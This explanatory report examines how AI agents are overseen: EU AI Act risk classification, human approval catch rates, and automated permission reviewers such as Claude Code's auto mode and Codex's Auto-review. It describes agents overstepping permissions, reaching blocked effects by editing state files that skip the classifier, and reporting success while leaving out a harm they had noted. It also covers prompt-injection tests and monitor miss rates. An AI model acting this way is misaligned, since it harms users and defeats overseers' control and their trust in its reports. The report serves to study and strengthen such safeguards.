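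A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), its legal status depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the vendor sells the agent for summarising documents and scheduling meetings, the law doesn't initially treat it as a hiring tool.

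That can change when the shop starts using the agent to rank applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The shop could then be responsible for technical documentation and risk management for an agent it didn't build. The article doesn't specify whether a manager who pastes in a few CVs once has changed the purpose, or whether the shop has to adopt the practice more formally.

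In this situation, the Omnibus requires the original vendor to give the shop technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. A shop that ignores such a statement could therefore have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

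According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, a provider can't use a disclaimer to avoid the high-risk category if people are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose. Vendors of general agents may find it hard to judge whether people will, since almost any agent that can read a document can also rank CVs.

The agent's software, tools and credentials don't change, and it makes the same kinds of tool calls as before, so a gate that checks each call would not stop the new use. To detect it, the shop would have to ask its staff what they do with the agent, or look for tasks that involve applicants.

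Software development isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III, so a coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category, even if it has a token that can delete every customer's records. Nothing in the accounts of the PocketOS deletion suggests that the agent was managing critical infrastructure. An agent could be high-risk if a company used it as a safety component in the electricity supply, or in a product whose failure could injure someone.

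Other laws still apply to the coding agent. If a European company lost its customers' bookings in this way, the loss would probably be a personal data breach under the GDPR, because the definition includes accidental destruction. The GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data with suitable security measures, including the ability to restore access to it after an incident. These duties give a company a legal reason to restrict the agent's token and keep separate backups, but they don't make the agent high-risk.

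### The case for each approach

The best argument for classifying by purpose is that an action alone often doesn't show who could be harmed. An agent that writes the number 3 in a spreadsheet might be rating a kettle or a job applicant. It could consistently rate applicants from one ethnic group lower even though every entry is reversible and within its permissions. The harm occurs when someone relies on those ratings to reject applicants, who may never learn that the ratings exist.

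Knowing the purpose also lets providers test a system before anyone uses it. A provider can check a hiring tool for discrimination because it knows which groups to compare and what a wrong result would mean, but it can't run a comparable test on a general ability to write to spreadsheets. A list of uses also lets companies work out their duties in advance, without analysing millions of possible tool calls.

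But this approach depends on a stable, honestly described purpose, and general agents often don't have one. Providers also have an incentive to describe their systems narrowly. The list can also be slow to change, because the Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas. Adding coding agents as a new area would require new legislation.

Classifying by action avoids these problems because the software can check a deletion request without knowing its purpose. A gate therefore still works when staff give the agent a job nobody foresaw when the company bought the agent. It can also act before harm occurs, whereas a regulator usually learns about a deleted database afterwards.

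The weakness of this approach is that software can only check the effects it can observe. A gate could stop the shop's agent from emailing 480 rejections without approval, but it wouldn't make the ranking that led to them fair.

A company can use both classifications, since they lead to different safeguards. It should test the ranking tool's results for discrimination and have someone read applications from the whole list. It should also remove the coding agent's permission to delete production data. Applying the AI Act's full documentation requirements to every coding agent would be expensive and might not remove an unrestricted token stored in a file.

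## How well people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them

Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong, whether they are reading job applications or confirming a database deletion. In three recent experiments, reviewers stopped between about one in seven and three in four of the actions they should have refused.

### What a person can add

The gates around the refund tool can only compare a call with the shop's records. An employee may know that the supplier recalled this kettle last week, or that the customer phoned yesterday and asked for an exchange instead. She may also know what a colleague meant by an unclear request such as "clean up old branches". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release can't replace this kind of judgment. Developers build agents to choose their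 own steps, so nobody can list every sequence that might go wrong.

A person can also refuse, and can answer for the decision afterwards. If the employee approves the $4,000 laptop refund, the shop can ask her why, and a customer whose claim she rejects can argue with her. This matters even more when governments make decisions about people. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a deeply held principle that officials should respond to individual circumstances, which an algorithm with fixed rules can't do.

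These advantages depend on attention, and an employee answering her sixtieth prompt of the afternoon may not have much left.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and published the results in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

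Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but so would a difference between the testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

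Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It published the figures when it announced auto mode as the default, and a low score for people made that automated reviewer look better. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database was at stake. But people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The study can't show which effect was larger.

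In Anthropic's data from ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that they miss harmful actions, because if only one prompt in 5,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve even more. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which is more informative because it suggests that people read plans. But 39% isn't a catch rate, since many of those users probably wanted a different design and hadn't spotted a danger.

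Many actions never reach a reviewer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The measured rates can go straight into the rule for deciding when a review pays for itself. In the earlier database example, the expected loss was $10 per change and a review cost $0.75:

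```text
early in a session        0.17  × $10  =  $1.70 saved
all testers together      0.136 × $10  =  $1.36 saved
after 50 or more prompts  0.05  × $10  =  $0.50 saved
```

Late in a session, the saving falls below the $0.75 cost of a review, but that figure assumes every review takes 45 seconds. A tired employee who glances at each prompt for five seconds costs about eight cents per review, so her reviews would again save more than they cost while letting 19 of 20 harmful changes through. A review can therefore be worth its cost and still leave the database poorly protected. Even at the average catch rate of 13.6%, the expected loss falls only from $10 to $8.64 per change.

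### Giving the reviewer more information

Reviewers do better when they can see what an action will do. Hossain and colleagues, who built the monitor that traces files back to their sources, also tested an approval screen based on its records. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of four screens to a different group of 20. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and in six the agent was about to do something the user had prohibited, such as sending an auditor raw invoice rows instead of totals.

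The simplest approval screen showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, showed the same facts as the log but connected them. For example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor.

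| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimated that the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the Ledger may have made no difference.

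Reviewers took about twice as long with the Ledger as with the short description, found the work more demanding and refused more harmless actions. The Ledger didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 of these harmful actions whether they saw the Ledger or the log. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of files.

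A summary can also mislead. If the monitor misses a source, the summary may describe a dangerous action as harmless, which gives the reviewer less reason to check it. The study used only correct summaries, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing wrong ones next. They cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

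### Approving what nobody asked for

The simulated assistant that Yan used to study permission rules was also used to compare three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, followed the assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

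One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action, and blocked about 60% of the overreach. In a second group, of 44, an automated reviewer handled eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. The 54% of overreach that this group blocked therefore came from human decisions. The third group, of 35, wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%.

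The third group did worse mostly because participants approved unrequested actions when the assistant asked. They approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under their rules. The experiment doesn't show why this group approved more. Its gap with the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its gap with the second did not. Yan had also recruited some extra participants directly into the third group, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

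Participants reported a high degree of control under all three designs, even though the protection differed. A company therefore can't judge whether its staff are in control of an agent by asking them whether they feel in control.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away. Approving an overreach is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than approving a command that Anthropic had chosen because it was obviously dangerous.

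The results also don't show that fewer prompts made people more careful. The first group answered 18 prompts and blocked at least as much overreach as the second, which answered ten. People spent an average of just over two minutes making decisions, so the task may have been too short for fatigue to set in.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The three experiments measured different things under different conditions:

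| Study | What reviewers should have refused | How common it was | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A breach of the user's stated limits | 6 of 12 decisions | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | An action beyond the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | About 40% to 60%, depending on the design |

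Anthropic's testers had a coding task to do and didn't know that the study was about permission prompts. The volunteers in the Ledger study only had to review actions, and the better screens repeated the restriction the volunteers were supposed to enforce. Because the studies differed in so many ways, nobody can attribute the difference in their results to a single cause. One plausible cause is how often harmful actions appeared, since psychologists have studied how the frequency of targets affects people who search X-ray images and luggage.

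Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Observers in that study missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the searches, but 30% of targets that appeared in one search in a hundred, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same problem among newly trained airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

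People miss rare targets partly because they adjust to what they expect. When most bags are harmless, searchers need more evidence before they report a weapon, and they decide faster that a bag is safe. When an experiment quoted by Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, put a target in 98% of the bags, false alarms went up instead. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people also miss targets because they get so used to answering "nothing there" that they answer before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses to drifting attention.

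People can miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In the database example, one change in 5,000 is harmful, so an employee who spends 45 seconds on each would work for about 62 hours, on average, between one harmful change and the next. Reading a command is different from searching an image, so the laboratory percentages may not carry over. Still, reviewers probably catch a larger share of harmful actions in experiments where half the actions are harmful than they would in a real company. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently.

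### Trusting the machine's suggestion

The rarity of harmful actions would be a problem even if reviewers received no advice. An approval prompt adds a second problem because the agent has already proposed an answer. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that separated the effect of such advice from ordinary inattention.

Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, though the instruments clearly showed them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

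The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Across all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid made them worse at catching its own failures, which is what people are supposed to do when asked to approve an action.

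Experience doesn't remove this bias. In flight-simulator trials reported in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a warning without other signs wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar result by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 images, so these aren't accuracy rates for a working clinic.

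Making people accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. For the shop, this weakens the argument that an employee will review a refund properly because her name is on it.

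### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded, drawing on research of this kind, that these policies rely on abilities people mostly don't have. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by software, which leaves the same loophole as the word "solely" in the GDPR. Others leave the final decision to an official, or require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official understands the system and doesn't depend on it too much.

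He argues that even the stricter policies fail. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode the recommendations of risk-assessment software, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people it had recommended for release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong predictions more.

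Green also argues that when lawmakers believe human oversight works, a reviewer makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, so officials examine the system itself less closely. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Green replies that if the tool wasn't good enough to use on its own, there was little evidence that a judge's involvement would fix that.

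Oversight can also shift blame to the reviewer. Agency leaders choose the algorithm and set the working conditions, but the official who approved a wrong result looks responsible for it. Similarly, if the shop's manager gives the agent an uncapped payments key and one employee 400 refunds a day to approve, the employee could be blamed for the laptop refund.

Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the proposal. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. His requirements would go further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which sets no minimum catch rate.

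The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He himself cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Mitchell and colleagues share his doubts about current oversight and add that long use of automation can erode the skills a reviewer needs, but they believe better interfaces, training and working arrangements can help. Their position paper doesn't test these measures. The Ledger study gives them some support, since people approved far fewer harmful actions when they could see the relevant facts.

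A poor reviewer is also less likely to make matters worse when approving or refusing an agent's actions, such as refunds, than when overruling a risk score in court. A judge who ignores the software can replace a good recommendation with a bad decision. An employee who can only approve or refuse a refund can't create a new payment, and a mistaken refusal usually just annoys the customer and causes a delay. This doesn't apply to job applications, because refusing an applicant by mistake is itself harmful.

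His second point is harder to answer. If the shop leaves the payments key uncapped because an employee checks every refund, and that employee catches one bad refund in seven, the system is more dangerous than it would be with a $50 cap and no reviewer.

### Fewer prompts, and more useful ones

Besides making more actions reversible, the shop can ask for approval only when an action needs judgment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending people only higher-impact or uncertain actions. It also reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down with approval prompts or show them innocent-looking summaries of harmful actions.

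Asking people to review a plan replaces many small decisions with a single larger one, and Anthropic's 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with the plan. But the agent writes the plan before it has read the customer's email or seen an error message. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The software should compare each later call with the approved plan and ask for approval again when a consequential call departs from it.

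When a prompt is necessary, it should show the action's effects, and not just a command like those in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. An approval screen for the laptop refund could look like this:

```text
Shop's rule     Refund damaged goods only
Action          Refund $4,000.00 on order 9020 to the original card
Effect          Customer keeps a delivered laptop and gets all her money back
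Evidence        Customer's email. No photo, no returned parcel   [open]
Not known       Whether the laptop is damaged

[Refuse]        [Approve this refund only]
```

The software should fill in the amount and order number from the tool call and the shop's records, never from the agent's description of what it is doing. The screen includes a line about missing evidence because a reviewer could mistake a blank space for a check that found nothing wrong. It gives no recommendation because people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. For the same reason, the shop could show the evidence before the proposed refund when a claim is difficult.

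Approval should then cover only what the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Yang Wang on cases in which the action a coding agent runs differs from the one the user approved. To prevent this, the software can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and compare it just before running the action:

```python
approved = fingerprint(tool, arguments, file_contents)
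# an employee approves exactly this
require(fingerprint(tool, arguments, file_contents) == approved)
run_once(tool, arguments)
```

If the agent changes the amount from $40 to $4,000 after the approval, the fingerprints differ and the software blocks the refund. The fingerprint needs to include file contents for a command such as `python3 setup.py`, because the command stays the same when somebody edits the script. The software should also repeat its checks on the order, because another employee may have refunded it since the approval.

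### Testing reviewers and letting them refuse

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. Adding a countdown to the "Approve" button or having a second employee check the same screen may therefore do little to help reviewers catch harmful actions.

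The shop could adapt the method that worked by adding fake harmful refunds to the queue, blocking them from reaching the payments company, and telling employees immediately whether they caught each one. This might not improve their attention. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases detected cancer no better than having two people read each image.

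The tests would still be useful as a measurement. If employees caught 50 of 100 fake refunds, their true catch rate on similar cases would probably be between 40% and 60%. The shop could use that figure in its decision rule instead of the one from Anthropic's testers. It would have to keep the fakes realistic and fairly rare, or employees would learn to recognise them and the measured catch rate would be too high.

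Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers before their attention fades, teaching them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising the work they supervise. An employee who still handles some complaints herself is more likely to know what a cracked kettle looks like in a photo. Reviewers also need time. A request that waits too long should expire without running, so that nobody feels pressure to approve it just to clear a backlog.

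Refusing a refund must be as easy as approving one. If the shop judges employees by how many refunds they close in an hour, a careful reviewer will look slow. She should be able to refuse without first proving fraud, and to get the agent's refund limit lowered when it keeps making the same bad request. Otherwise she will remain responsible for a limit that only her manager can change.

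## Automated reviewers and when they should hand over to a person

Software companies now use language models to answer approval prompts, which a program can do all day without fatigue. Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review setting in OpenAI's Codex both pass a proposed action to a second model, which allows or blocks it before it runs. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October 2026, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

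### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier, the model that decides whether an action can go ahead. According to Anthropic, fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and the user's own narrow allow rules still apply. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because a developer can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

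It works in two stages. The model first answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the model flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. If it received the explanations, it might allow a deletion because the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved it. Tool results can contain planted instructions, so a separate probe scans them and adds a warning to the agent's prompt if they look suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the explanations and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

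Withholding tool results means that if the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. A similar classifier for the refund agent would have a worse problem if the shop passed customers' emails to it as user messages, because it might treat a customer's demand as authorisation. The shop would have to supply the emails as tool results instead and write its refund policy into the classifier's rules.

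When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if it is running without a user interface.

### Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer assesses only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include edits outside the permitted folders and network requests that the sandbox blocks.

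| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without automated review | File reads, edits inside the project, and whatever narrow allow rules cover | Anything the sandbox and its rules already permit |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls, plus some facts about the code repository | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool results |
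| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

The reviewer in Codex can also make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. These checks could show where a job number came from, but text planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer too. A user can override a denial for one retry of exactly the same action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

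*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, so the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a security guarantee, because testers misled it into approving commands. A model that hid its intentions could also do harm inside the sandbox, where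 no reviewer would check its actions.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic published three tests of auto mode's classifier in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

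The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. On the 52 real cases, a 17% miss rate means about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate is 9% to 30%, and that assumes the cases were a random sample of overreach. They weren't. Each came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might miss more of those cases too.

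The two-stage design may explain why most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the cases, so the second stage probably caused more than half of the final misses by releasing actions that the first had flagged. The second stage releases a dangerous action only if something suggests that the user wanted it, and real sessions contain many remarks that resemble permission, such as "clean up the PR". Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

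Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are harmful. With these rates:

```text
harmful       10 × 0.83   =  about 8 blocked, 2 allowed
harmless   9,990 × 0.004  =  about 40 blocked
```

Only one in six blocked actions is harmful, even though the false-alarm rate is tiny, because harmless actions are far more common. If two in 10,000 actions were harmful, as in the earlier database example, about one in 25 blocked actions would be harmful. This is a good reason to return a blocked action to the agent first. A false alarm then usually leads to just one retry, while sending all 48 blocked actions to an employee would interrupt her 40 times unnecessarily.

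An employee who does have to review actions, though, would probably spot harmful ones more reliably among the blocked actions than in the whole stream. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, and one in six blocked actions is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. She would never see the two harmful actions that the classifier allowed.

The first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten harmful actions but block roughly 850 harmless ones. A company might accept that rate of false alarms for an agent that accesses a production database a few times a day, but probably not for one that runs thousands of routine commands.

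### The August 2026 comparison with people

Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers on the same dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have added almost no protection.

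Nobody had asked for these commands, so they were relatively easy cases for a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent. The 89% therefore doesn't replace the March figure for real overreach.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the sessions on Anthropic's scales for harm and authorisation. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity tested.

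This comparison reflects ordinary work better than the experiment does, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people who chose it may have had different tasks, habits or safeguards. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If the safety systems had flagged, for example, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. A fairer test would assign the mode at random and inspect a sample of all sessions.

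Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the system by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks in that test, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic hadn't seen.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex for Anthropic. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so the classifier had little left to prevent. Auto-review made a bigger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test didn't use Anthropic's or OpenAI's own browser safeguards,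 and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, their benchmark of 128 prompts that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

The prompts covered deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers varied how clearly the user named the target, how many things the action could affect, and how risky the environment was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts and took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus judged whether the user had permitted each action, and people checked its judgments.

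Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. When the agent lacked the command it expected to use, it often achieved the same effect by editing a file that recorded the state of the job or service. The miss rate reached 92.9% in the file clean-up tasks. Version control can reverse an edit to source code, but it helps less if another program has already acted on the changed file.

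File edits explain only part of the result. The published figures can be separated like this:

| | Harmful actions | Blocked | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 27 (29.7%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Edits that bypassed it | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked harmless ones about as often as harmful ones, so on these tasks it apparently couldn't tell what the user had permitted. A stricter setting wouldn't have fixed this, because it would have blocked more of both.

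Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the actions in their test were harmful. Anthropic's cases came from real work where somebody had noticed the overreach. The benchmark also predates the changes to auto mode described in August. Neither figure is a general miss rate, but a company whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems should take the higher one seriously.

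Some disagreement over whether an action was authorised is unavoidable, because even a better classifier can't recover a decision that the user never expressed. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 changes by an office agent were authorised and answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings.

### Better evidence or a second reviewer

A command such as `python3 setup.py` can hide harm from a classifier as well as from a person. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. They paired each task with one that used the same command but a harmless tool.

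They ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm. They then replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, lists what changed and shows the list to a reviewing model. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the tasks' harmless counterparts. Both versions used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so 62.7% isn't the harm rate for auto mode as Anthropic supplies it.

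Observing the effects worked better than predicting them. In another version of the test, a model predicted the effects from the code, which prevented most of the harm but led the reviewer to block 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when the effects were observed. Observing effects doesn't work for refunds, which can't be rolled back. It also assumes that a tool behaves the same way outside the sandbox, and an attacker could write one that doesn't.

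Adding another reviewer is easier, but it can block a lot of legitimate work. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,215 access requests with written policies. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Adding OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer removed the wrong approval, but it also refused 171 requests that the policies permitted. Ordinary policy software had supplied the correct answers, so a company with rules this precise could use that software instead of either model.

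Jing and colleagues also found that a request can be blocked without the reviewer having reached a decision. When they asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 requests, and the software blocked all of those. A company that counted only the harmful actions prevented would have rated this reviewer as excellent.

### Asking the agent to check itself

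The simplest reviewer would be the agent itself, which has already read everything relevant. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each of its 600 tasks, the agent can notice the harm only by combining facts from different pages. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. Her record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and the session page says the hot tub is at 40 °C.

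General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 made the harmful booking, or its equivalent, in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate was 1.1% to 22.0%.

The researchers then showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With step-by-step reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. Yet in the actual runs they had carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and when asked about those cases, they answered "stop" for more than four-fifths of them. Some models had written down the conflict before confirming the booking, then reported success without mentioning it.

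The researchers paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the final page and asked whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with reasoning. The agent often detected a problem if the personal fact was on the site it was using, but rarely if it had read the fact earlier in an email.

A self-check is therefore useful but not enough to protect a consequential action. A separate reviewer given all the relevant pages would probably catch more, and software could enforce its answer. The reviewer would also need a lower false-alarm rate, since the models output "stop" for 9% to 15% of the harmless versions. At that rate, it would block about 900 to 1,500 of 10,000 harmless actions.

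The newest proprietary models caused much less harm, in 3.6% of runs or fewer, but they also completed fewer of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action in its main test and completed 78.4% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol on its low setting completed 83.6% and caused harm in 3.6% of runs. The websites and hazards were artificial and each task ran once per setting, so the results may not carry over to a real shop.

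### Which cases should go to a person

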